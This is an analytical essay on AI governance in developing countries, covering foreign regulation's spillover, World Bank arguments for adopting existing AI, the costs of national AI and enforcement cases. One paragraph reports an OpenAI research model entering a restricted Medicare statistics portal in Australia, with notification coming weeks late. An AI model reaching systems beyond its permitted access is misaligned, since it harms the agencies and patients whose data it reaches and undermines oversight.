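The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A developer that makes a model less likely to help with cyberattacks in order to comply will probably sell the same model in Ghana, because training a separate one is expensive. The developer must also publish a summary of its training content, which an official in Accra can read without requesting access.

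Other European duties do less for people outside the EU. Companies must tell people in the EU when they are talking to an AI chatbot, but can leave the notice out elsewhere. If the AI Office orders a model off the European market, the company can keep selling it in Africa. Developers must also assess "systemic" risks, but the Act defines these by their impact on the EU market, so a developer could comply without studying fraud in Uganda.

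高 reports that any person or organisation can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach within the Office's exclusive remit. A hospital in Nairobi might therefore be able to complain, but only about a breach of European law.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through the chamber, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The EU has also postponed its rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products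 until August 2028.

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" document that recommends internal controls and an external auditor. Görgen points out that the auditor's reports would go to a committee that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, identified as each company's own board. No public authority in the United States or abroad would receive them.

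California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and does not require the victims to be in California. Officials in other countries can read the published frameworks, but developers send their incident reports to California's emergency services office.

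China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Some services must pass a security assessment before launch. If the company exports the same model, foreign users may benefit from that assessment, but they also get any changes the company made to it to meet Chinese rules on political content. Separate Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated material, but a developer that releases an open-weight model cannot make a foreign company keep the labels.

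| Duty | Where it exists | Likely effect in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce dangerous behaviour in the model | EU | Useful if the company sells the same model everywhere |
| Publish safety or training information | EU, California | Useful to any regulator with staff to read it |
| Report incidents to an authority | EU, California | Little, unless the authority shares the report |
| Assess a service before launch | China | Indirect, and only if the exported model is the same |
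| Label AI-generated content | EU, China | Depends on whether companies keep the labels |
| Withdraw a model from the market | EU | None directly |

### Dependence on a few governments

The main objection to control at the source is that countries without a vote would depend on the priorities and goodwill of a few governments. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that every state should have the chance to shape the rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the same day that Africa must have a stake in those rules. South Africa's president had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call three days earlier, so a government can support control at the source without consenting to whatever the producing countries decide.

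Governments of the countries where frontier AI is built may want to prevent a global catastrophe but have little interest in small frauds in Uganda. They may also use safety powers for other purposes. Pakistan has warned against gatekeeping, and the United States briefly blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026, as MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported. Richer countries have similar worries. A memo presented by Uppsala University (2026) warns mid-sized economies that adopting foreign frontier AI means depending on the states that control it.

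But without these controls, most importing countries would depend on the developers instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed creating their own standards body, whose planned tasks include deciding how companies report incidents, according to Görgen. A regulator in Dhaka would have no more say in that body than it has in the US Congress. Binding rules in California or Brussels at least give somebody the power to demand an answer from the company.

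Supporters of control at the source can also reply that it works better alongside local capacity, as the Australian government's experience in 2026 illustrates. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health system. The company notified the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Görgen writes that the company had known since August and sent the notice to a public mailbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the notification had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026).

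If the law had required the developer to tell an affected government within three days of discovering an intrusion, Australia would have known weeks earlier. This duty would not have helped between the intrusion in June and its discovery in August, when only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian agency could have detected it. A poorer country would need the same duty on the developer, as well as an official who reads the notice, knows which systems to check and can tell whether the company's account is true.

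## The case for development first, by using foreign AI or by building national AI

Many governments and development economists see AI mainly as a remedy for slow growth and for shortages of doctors, teachers and engineers, and they don't want the regulation of frontier models to come first. Better rules in California or Brussels could make a foreign model safer for a clinic in Accra, but the clinic would still need electricity and nurses who know how to use AI. These governments and economists care more about such needs, but they disagree about how to get AI's benefits. Some would use the AI that foreign companies already sell and regulate it lightly, while others want their country to build its own models and data centres.

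### Using the AI that already exists

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the fullest case for using existing AI. The bank describes three steps. A country adopts AI when its people use off-the-shelf products, adapts it when local firms and ministries fit those products to local languages and conditions, and advances it by building frontier systems. The bank says every country should take the first two steps, but very few can afford the third. It expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's economic output in 2025. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit (World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026)).

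AI tools can perform poorly when they are not adapted to local conditions. When researchers tried a British model for triaging suspected COVID-19 patients on data from Vietnam, its performance fell sharply because the patients were so different. A tool that screens for eye disease in people with diabetes rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics did not match the training images. Fixing problems like these takes local data and some computing power, but costs far less than training a new frontier model.

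The bank's favourite examples are what it calls "small AI", tools that do a narrow job and work where power and internet access are poor. In Ghana, a tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for half an hour twice a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at about $5 per student.

People in middle-income countries took up AI quickly. According to the World Bank, these countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* put their share at more than 40% in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The share may have fallen as use grew in richer countries, or the two figures may come from different methods. But high-income countries have only 17% of the world's people, so the average person in a middle-income country was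 still using ChatGPT much less than the average person in a rich one. In low-income countries, fewer than 5% of people have even basic digital skills.

The risk to jobs also looks smaller in developing countries. The bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs there, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could also make another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive. But many of the jobs at risk are in offices and call centres, which have been a route into the middle class in countries like India and the Philippines.

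The evidence that AI improves public services is still thin. The bank's researchers looked at 9,762 studies of AI in digital health and found only 17 that measured its causal effect on health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only those small businesses that were already doing well. Even in the bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies. The bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to slower adoption, which is its best argument for acting quickly.

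### The fiscal argument

Government debt makes adoption more attractive. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt across much of the developing world leaves little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that governments often measure the full cost of such policy poorly. Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, thinks governments can do better by improving their own governance and creating conditions in which businesses use AI productively.

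The cost of an industrial policy could go unmeasured. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. The revenue it gives up will depend on how profitable those companies become and how many would have come anyway, and none of it will appear in the budget as spending. Uzbekistan offers data centres discounted electricity, so the state could face a larger bill if power becomes more expensive. If neighbouring countries offer better terms, they may all end up subsidising investment that one of them would have received anyway.

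Even some supporters of a larger AI industry oppose these incentives. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants democratic countries to build more AI infrastructure, but advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts.

The fiscal argument is much weaker against data centres that private investors pay for. According to the World Bank, developing countries now attract about 40% of new foreign investment projects in data centres. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, counts almost 3,000 centres built in emerging and developing economies since 2000, more than half of them in the past few years. These projects may cost the state little, but it has little control over them because the investors decide who uses the machines.

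### Nigeria, Argentina and the World Bank on risk

Nigeria's government presents caution about AI as a threat to development. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, said "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, farming, education and government.

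This argument is about priorities, and Nigeria does not oppose regulation in general. It scores above the world average on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and its legislators are debating a broad AI law. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta under existing consumer and data protection rules.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, goes much further. He told the General Assembly that government control of AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised "the commitment to not regulate preemptively", along with tax incentives and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents. The limited liability could mean a cap on damages or just the ordinary protection that shareholders have. Under a cap, the victims of a faulty agent would bear any loss above the limit. Argentina, like Nigeria, is debating proposals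 for a broad AI law, so Milei's position is not settled national policy.

Milei's argument has some force. Early rules can be badly wrong about a new technology, and a small company is less able than Google to pay for compliance. Argentina could also attract developers who find Europe too restrictive.

The World Bank agrees with Milei that governments shouldn't rush to copy the EU's AI Act. It thinks the evidence on such laws is too new to recommend them to every developing country, and it would start with voluntary industry standards and the laws a country already has. But it disagrees with him on timing. The benefits of AI arrive slowly, as schools, power supplies and skills improve, whereas harm can spread as soon as a government connects a faulty system to an existing service. The bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government system confused her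 late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner. Journalists and campaigners later found thousands of similar errors. The bank therefore wants safeguards from the start, and would make the most important voluntary standards compulsory where rights or public safety are at stake.

The bank also disputes that regulation is what holds AI back. In its survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, firms could cite laws and regulations as a reason for not using AI, but the main reasons they gave were a lack of knowledge and the cost. About 43% of responding officials from low- and lower-middle-income countries said that a lack of policies, frameworks and standards held back their government's own use of AI. However, the surveyed firms were mostly potential users of AI, while Milei hopes to attract developers, who may care more about liability.

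Reliance on voluntary standards is the weakest part of the bank's advice. The bank says that companies profit from AI without bearing all of its social costs, that a few technical experts and firms often shape the standards, and that developing countries have limited influence over them. A standard for managing risk inside a Nigerian bank also does not stop a criminal abroad from using AI to attack it. In 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack on several ministries. A country that puts more services online to adopt AI gives attackers more targets, so it needs to pay for cybersecurity at the same time.

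### The case for building national AI

India's government wants the country to develop its own AI in addition to using other countries' products. S. Jaishankar, its external affairs minister, told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. He also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South, which suggests that India expects to supply AI as well as use it. The government offers start-ups and researchers computing power at reduced prices, and an Indian company, Sarvam AI, has begun to develop models from scratch.

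The most obvious argument for national AI is that a foreign company or government can withdraw a service. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since 2018, and in 2026 it briefly blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models. United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide*, a May 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes groups of allied countries that decide who gets the most advanced AI and on what terms. Marwala thinks the opportunity for developing countries to gain access is narrowing, and compares an AI strategy without infrastructure to "a map without a road".

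A second worry is the gradual loss of control over standards and data. Kennedy (2026), in *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide*, warns that closed, bundled systems can lead to "vendor lock-in", in which a country cannot easily switch suppliers and its institutions may lose control. Suppose the East African health ministry buys servers, software and support as a package from one supplier. The package is quick to install and cheap at first. A few years later, the patient records are in the supplier's format, the nurses know only its software, and the supplier decides when to retire a version that the ministry has tested. The ministry can still make its own rules, but it cannot easily switch to another supplier.

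Marwala also argues on economic grounds. Poor countries used to grow by moving from farming to factories and then to services, and he thinks automation is removing each of these steps. In his view, owning data, models and computing power would give a country something to sell other than cheap labour. Services show some early signs of the problem. The World Bank cites one large freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing, or could increase it.

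The UN Scientific Panel warns that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity are likely to lose specialists. This is another reason to build that capacity nationally, and it directly concerns governance.

Another reason to build national or regional AI is to serve local languages better. Lelapa AI, an African company, trained its InkubaLM model directly in five African languages, and regional projects in Latin America and South-East Asia have produced models that sometimes outperform the largest global ones in local languages. These are the most convincing examples of national or regional AI, because they meet a need that big developers have neglected and don't require a country to compete at the frontier.

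### What building would cost

"National AI" can mean anything from a modest language model to a domestic chip industry, and the costs differ enormously. The table compares World Bank figures with the budget of Kenya's data protection office.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending by five American companies in 2026 | $775 billion |
| Hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025 | More than $7 billion |
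| One machine for making the most advanced chips | At least $220 million |
| One machine for making older types of chip | $5–90 million |
| Kenya's data protection office, 2024–25 | $6.7 million |

The hardware in Colossus cost as much as running the Kenyan office for about a thousand years. The cost of the hardware in leading AI supercomputers has been growing by a factor of 1.9 each year. At that rate, a leading machine would cost about 25 times as much by the time a government had saved for five years to buy one. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The World Bank's total is about $100 billion higher, as spending totals vary with what researchers count, but the difference hardly matters to a country that could not afford either amount.

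Income differences make the hardware even less affordable. One claim is that chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times more relative to income. Nobody can check this figure without knowing the chip, the year and the comparison country, but it could be true even if African buyers paid the same price as everyone else. A chip that sells for $30,000 worldwide would cost about seven months' income per person in a country where that income is $50,000 a year, and 15 years' income where it is $2,000. The second country pays 25 times more relative to income only because it is poorer. The claim is therefore a reasonable description of affordability, but it isn't evidence that sellers overcharge Africa or that tariffs are the problem. The same arithmetic applies to renting a foreign cluster in dollars.

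Building costs may also differ between countries. IFC finds that the cost of expanding data-centre capacity tends to rise faster in upper-middle-income countries than in high-income ones, possibly because rich countries have better access to technology and larger economies of scale. High-income countries have 77% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to customers, while low-income countries have less than 0.1%.

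The World Bank warns in a chapter of its report, *AI's Political Impact*, that pursuing "AI sovereignty" could become a development trap. A data centre in Nairobi may still depend on American chips and software, and if an American company runs it, US law may apply to the data inside. Residents may object to its use of land, water and power, as they have in Johor, Malaysia, and a government that has made the project a matter of national pride cannot easily move it abroad. If every country builds its own system, each also loses the savings of a large shared market.

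These are good arguments against self-sufficiency, but few supporters of national AI propose it. India wants its own models but is also courting foreign cloud companies, and Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in data centres there by 2029. Marwala mainly wants international institutions to help pay for infrastructure and skills. The bank recommends a middle path in which countries use several suppliers, keep their systems compatible and use open-weight models where they can. Kennedy similarly recommends that countries finance access to AI on good terms instead of owning all the infrastructure.

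Using several suppliers is becoming easier. Dhanani (2026) reports in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are expanding the technology they offer to the global South. Having more suppliers makes renting AI less risky, but a ministry will benefit only if it can move its data and staff from one supplier to another.

### What a government needs in order to govern AI

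Economic growth and protection from foreign pressure may be good reasons to build national AI. Whether a government needs its own models and computing power to govern AI is a separate question, and the answer depends on the task.

| Task | What it needs | Does the state need its own compute or model? |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules and set the terms of public contracts | Staff and law | No |
| Collect incident reports and order clinics to stop using a model | Staff, law and a list of users | No |
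| Test a chatbot's answers in local languages | Ordinary access to the model, and fluent speakers | No |
| Compare a new version of a model with an old one | Access to both versions | No, but the developer may have to cooperate |
| Read a model's internal activity | The model's parameters, or the developer's help, and some compute | No, if it can rent the compute |
| Test AI agents at scale in realistic settings | Access to the agents, and a lot of compute | Usually not, if it can rent the compute |
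| Test a model on confidential records | A secure system that the state controls | A small amount of compute |

Several developing countries have already restricted uses of technology with only staff and laws. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to create digital identities. In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, over non-consensual sexual images. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. The Grok case is the most useful example because the Philippines changed the behaviour of a foreign developer's model without building a rival. But officials could see the offending images for themselves, and it would have been much harder for them to find out whether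 the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

Public purchasing is another tool that needs no data centre. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) reports that governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about 13% of GDP on procurement, or roughly $5.4 trillion a year. AI is a small part of this so far. The total must also include China, because it implies a combined GDP of more than $41 trillion. A health ministry in a small country therefore has far less influence than the figure suggests, but it can still refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier reports dangerous answers and lets the ministry take its data elsewhere. Chile's public procurement agency already has model bidding documents that require AI suppliers to assess risks and demonstrate transparency.

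The computing needed to test a model through ordinary access is cheap. If a health ministry asked a chatbot 10,000 medical questions, each question and answer might use 2,000 tokens in English. In a local language that needs ten times as many tokens, the test would use 200 million. At $20 per million tokens, the price of a ChatGPT-class model in late 2022, the computing would cost $4,000. Two years later, equally capable models cost only $0.07 per million, though frontier models cost more. Paying doctors to write the questions and judge the answers would cost many times as much as the computing. For this task, a shortage of doctors who speak the language is a much bigger obstacle than a shortage of chips.

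Access to a model's internals is harder to get, and a national data centre would not provide it. A developer that refuses to share its parameters with Bangladesh can still refuse after Bangladesh buys a thousand chips. Only law, bargaining power or cooperation with another government's evaluators would change that. Marwala himself proposes a reform that would require no new infrastructure. He wants trade agreements to stop shielding source code and algorithms from scrutiny, so that governments can audit the systems used in their countries.

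Computing power becomes a constraint when evaluators want to run thousands of agents or inspect a large model themselves. Most regulators lack the machines for this, but they can usually rent them. If the cloud company also develops the model under test, it might learn what the regulator is looking for. The regulator could instead use a competitor's cloud or a shared regional centre, or buy a few servers. If a server that could run a large open-weight model cost $400,000, it would take about 6% of the Kenyan office's annual budget, which is a serious expense but far less than the cost of building frontier AI. A secure system of this size would also let a ministry test models on patient records without sending the records abroad.

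None of the tasks in the table requires a government to train a frontier model. The experience of countries with frontier developers suggests that building AI doesn't guarantee good governance. The US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments, and France, home of the model developer Mistral, lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A government that owns or subsidises a national model also has a conflict of interest, because its regulator may have to announce that the model is unsafe.

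The Panel's point about losing specialists is stronger. Someone who has trained a model knows where to look for its faults, and may leave a country that offers no such work. But a foreign company's data centre mostly employs electricians and network engineers, so it may do little to keep evaluators in the country. A well-paid testing team with rented computing power would probably do more to keep them. Small projects to build language models, like InkubaLM, could also give specialists experience in training models, and many countries could share the cost.

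National AI can also make a regulator's threats more believable. A health ministry will hesitate to block a foreign chatbot if every clinic depends on it, and the developer knows that. The ministry can insist on safer answers if the clinics can switch to another model within a week. A national model could provide that alternative, but a second foreign supplier and a contract that lets the ministry move its data would do the same for much less money.

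## Whether AI laws in developing countries can be enforced

A government can block a chatbot with little more than an order to the country's internet providers, but many governments are drafting far more ambitious AI rules. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) argues that the institutions needed to apply these rules do not exist. Chowdhury and Das are former civil servants from Bangladesh, and their main examples are Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia. They are right that the institutions are missing, but none of the four documents they discuss is a law. Regulators in several developing countries have also made large technology companies change or stop what they were doing, mostly under older laws not written for AI.

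### Bangladesh's draft policy

Bangladesh's interim government published a draft National AI Policy for 2026–2030 for public comment on 28 January 2026, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026). The draft sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and would ban social scoring and indiscriminate biometric surveillance. High-risk uses, such as those in healthcare, policing and credit, would need human oversight and an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom a system might harm and how. Hasan reports in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*, for Dhaka's Daily Star, that whoever deploys a high-risk system would be liable for the harm it causes, regardless of intent.

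Chowdhury and Das count seven proposed regulatory bodies, plus an independent oversight committee with "quasi-judicial powers". The committee is weaker in Hasan's account, where it would audit systems for bias and recommend that the government suspend the worst ones.

Chowdhury and Das contrast this plan with conditions in Bangladesh, where income is about $2,800 per person, 38% of the rural population has internet access, and major government databases cannot exchange data. Income alone is weak evidence of poor preparation, because India's is similar and India is much better prepared. The databases are stronger evidence. To check whether a welfare system wrongly cuts people off, an auditor has to compare its decisions with records of deaths, income and land, which in Bangladesh may be held in systems that do not connect.

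Staffing is the other weak point. New regulatory agencies in Bangladesh usually start with officials on loan from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed data governance authority to open with about a dozen people from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. The planned AI Innovation Fund, worth 2–2.5 billion taka (roughly $16–20 million) through 2030, is for research, development and commercial projects, so it would not pay for inspectors.

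Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, is less critical of the draft but finds the same gap. The draft gives day-to-day oversight to existing ministries, as the World Bank advises for countries with few regulators. But the agency meant to coordinate them was not yet operating in January, and the draft set no date for it to start. The oversight committee needed an act of parliament that nobody had written. The government also carried out almost nothing in its 2019–2020 AI strategy and never finalised a 2024 draft policy.

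The January draft has not become law either. Bangladesh elected a new government in February, and in July its technology minister, Fakir Mahbub Anam, said work on a national AI policy was still under way (BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026)). Bangladesh therefore has no AI law to enforce, and the January draft would not bring in a permanent AI act until 2030.

The other three examples are similar. Ghana launched an AI strategy in 2023 and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but the office the strategy promised did not exist when Chowdhury and Das wrote in April. Indonesia still had not set up the ethics council that its 2020 strategy called for. Rwanda's policy was to cost $76.5 million over five years, but in 2023, when Rwanda approved it, the government had found $1.2 million, less than 2%. Because that figure is old, it is weak evidence about Rwanda's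 position now.

A law can still be enforced even if its enforcement agency does not exist when the law passes. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018, but the authority that enforces it started work only in late 2020. Kenya passed its law in 2019, and its first commissioner took office a year later. Both agencies have since acted against some of the world's best-known technology companies. In each case, a statute created the agency and gave it legal powers. A strategy that only promises an agency gives nobody legal powers, and a new government can drop it without a vote.

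### Why governments copy European rules

Most governments that want an AI law start from a foreign one. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7% from Latin America and Africa. The EU's AI Act is an especially convenient model because a small drafting team can adapt its definitions, risk categories and lists of duties in weeks.

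Trade gives governments another reason to copy EU rules. A software company in Dhaka or Hanoi that sells to European customers already has to follow those rules, so similar ones at home save it from complying with two different sets. Legal scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". It made the EU's data protection regulation a model for much of the world, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the AI Act as having a similar influence.

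Donors can also influence AI policy. Germany's development agency and UNESCO worked with Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda on their policies, and Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, points out that donors often give aid with their own political and economic interests in mind. Companies can have similar influence. Chowdhury and Das say that a Google report recommending cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

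Prestige is harder to document, but Bangladesh's draft shows signs of it. The draft commits the country to ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, which could make it the first country in South Asia to join. It also aligns with guidance from ASEAN, although Bangladesh is not a member. SOAS, a university in London, reports that its doctoral scholar Nazam Laila drafted the text with leading national experts, so foreigners did not simply write it for Bangladesh.

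A country that copies another's AI law still needs people who can make it work. Suppose it requires an impact assessment for every AI system used in hospitals. A supplier writes 60 pages, a clerk checks that each heading has text under it, and the ministry files the document. This satisfies the law even though nobody has found out whether the system is safe. Development scholars call this isomorphic mimicry, a term borrowed from biology for institutions that look like working ones without doing the same job. Chowdhury and Das think such a law can be worse than none, because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe a regulator is watching.

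Europe has some of the same problems. By the August 2025 deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated the national bodies that would enforce the AI Act. The EU can tolerate the delay because its consumer, product safety and data protection authorities keep working in the meantime, whereas a country without such authorities has no other regulators to rely on.

### What imported rules can miss

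Even a well-staffed regulator could enforce the wrong rules. Okolo and Raji report critics' worries that European-style rules do not fit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. They contrast the EU's scheme with the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which groups risks by the kind of harm:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of scarce water
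- risks from the systems themselves, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The EU's risk levels mostly depend on what a system is used for and whether it could threaten people's health, safety or rights. They would cover a biased loan system in Accra, but they barely cover a data centre that takes a town's water. Okolo and Raji see the African Union's attention to the environment as a response to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The African Union's strategy is not binding, though, so there is no evidence yet that its categories would work better as law.

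Okolo and Raji are less consistent about national bills. They object to imported rules but use them as the standard for judging a Nigerian bill. They fault it for failing to sort risks into levels "like the EU Act", and for leaving out the sustainability and inclusive growth found in the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Their more practical criticisms are stronger. The Nigerian bill lacks detailed legal and technical requirements, and critics say a Kenyan bill on robotics and AI has no effective means of enforcement.

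LaForge makes a different objection, that rules which suit Brussels or Beijing could create human rights risks in Nairobi or Brasília. Bangladesh's previous government, for example, used a digital security law to arrest journalists and opponents for posts that officials disliked, which required no understanding of algorithms. An AI law could be abused in the same way, and the parts that are easiest to enforce may be the most open to abuse. A ministry that cannot test a frontier model can still prosecute a student for a satirical deepfake.

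### The laws in Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have gone further than Bangladesh by passing AI statutes. Vietnam's took effect on 1 March 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia says much of it was "lifted" from the EU's AI Act (*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*).

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes companies responsible for classifying the AI systems they put on the market as high, medium or low risk. They must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of high- and medium-risk systems through an online portal. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data, records and human control. An approved outside body must assess some of these systems, while companies can assess the others themselves. After a serious incident,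 the company must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall.

This design suits a ministry with few specialists, because companies do most of the compliance work and officials step in when something looks wrong. But the ministry then depends on companies to classify their products honestly. To catch a false classification, an inspector has to know what the system can do.

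Vietnam's rules limit what officials could learn about a frontier model in two ways. First, a company explaining its system to officials does not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. Inspectors can ask for technical files, logs and training data, but only within the limits of intellectual property law. Second, the decree that implements the AI law classifies AI systems and leaves out models, except where a model is part of a particular system (Index.vn). For example, a chatbot sold to hospitals would need a risk level, but its underlying model would not get a separate one for its ability to help with a cyberattack.

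The law is stronger on responsibility inside Vietnam. Foreign companies that supply high-risk systems must have a legal contact there, and must also have a commercial presence or authorised representative if the system needs outside certification. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim. A hospital in Hanoi is much easier to sue than a developer in California. But the hospital can recover the money from the developer only if their contract allows it, so a hospital with poor legal advice could end up paying for the developer's mistake.

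It is too early to say whether Vietnam enforces its AI rules. The first detailed guidance appeared on 30 April 2026 (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026), and a list of high-risk systems in six sectors took effect on 15 August (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). The list has 46 entries, and high-risk systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law leaves fines to later rules. Unlike Bangladesh, Vietnam has at least kept issuing its rules on a schedule.

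Kazakhstan's AI law came into force on 18 January 2026 (EY, 2025). The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is in charge of it, so the same body promotes and regulates AI. The law classifies systems by risk and autonomy. It bans those that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or detect their emotions without consent, and it requires labels on synthetic content, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment*.

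The fines for missing labels are small. According to Ismet.kz, a Kazakh business site, a large company is fined 100 times the monthly calculation index (a unit the state uses to set fines and benefits), which comes to less than $1,000. That is negligible for a global developer, but repeated violations can in some cases lead the state to suspend or ban the AI system, which would matter much more.

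Sector agencies in Kazakhstan also publish lists of trusted high-risk systems. An owner who wants a system listed must have it audited by a qualified outsider (The Legal 500). The government then doesn't need a large team of evaluators, provided the country has auditors who can test AI. The lists are less useful against a developer who doesn't care about being on them.

### What regulators have enforced

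The best-known enforcement cases in developing countries did not depend on new AI laws:

| Case | Law behind the action | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Meta's AI training, 2024 | Data protection law of 2018 | A market too large to abandon |
| Kenya and Worldcoin, 2023–2025 | Data protection law of 2019 | Scanners and staff inside the country, and a court |
| Nigeria and Meta, 2024–2025 | Consumer and data protection rules | A large market and a large fine |
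| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Rules on online content | Control over internet providers |

Brazil's case is the closest to frontier AI. In July 2024, its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts on Facebook and Instagram to train AI models, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it did not comply. Meta could have paid that fine indefinitely, but defying the order would have risked heavier penalties and a court fight in a country where it had more than 100 million users. It suspended some of its generative AI tools there and negotiated. The order delayed the training by about two months, until the authority let it resume at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the accounts of under-18s.

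Kenya's case took longer. Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paid people in cryptocurrency for their iris scans. In May 2023, the data protection office told it to stop collecting data, but it continued until the government suspended it that August. In May 2025, the High Court ruled on a challenge from the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan campaign group. It found that Worldcoin had not carried out a proper impact assessment and that consent bought with cryptocurrency was not valid. The judge ordered the company to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days, under the data protection office's supervision. It is much harder to make sure that no copy of the data survives on a server abroad than it was to stop the scans, which was fairly simple because officials could see the equipment and the queues.

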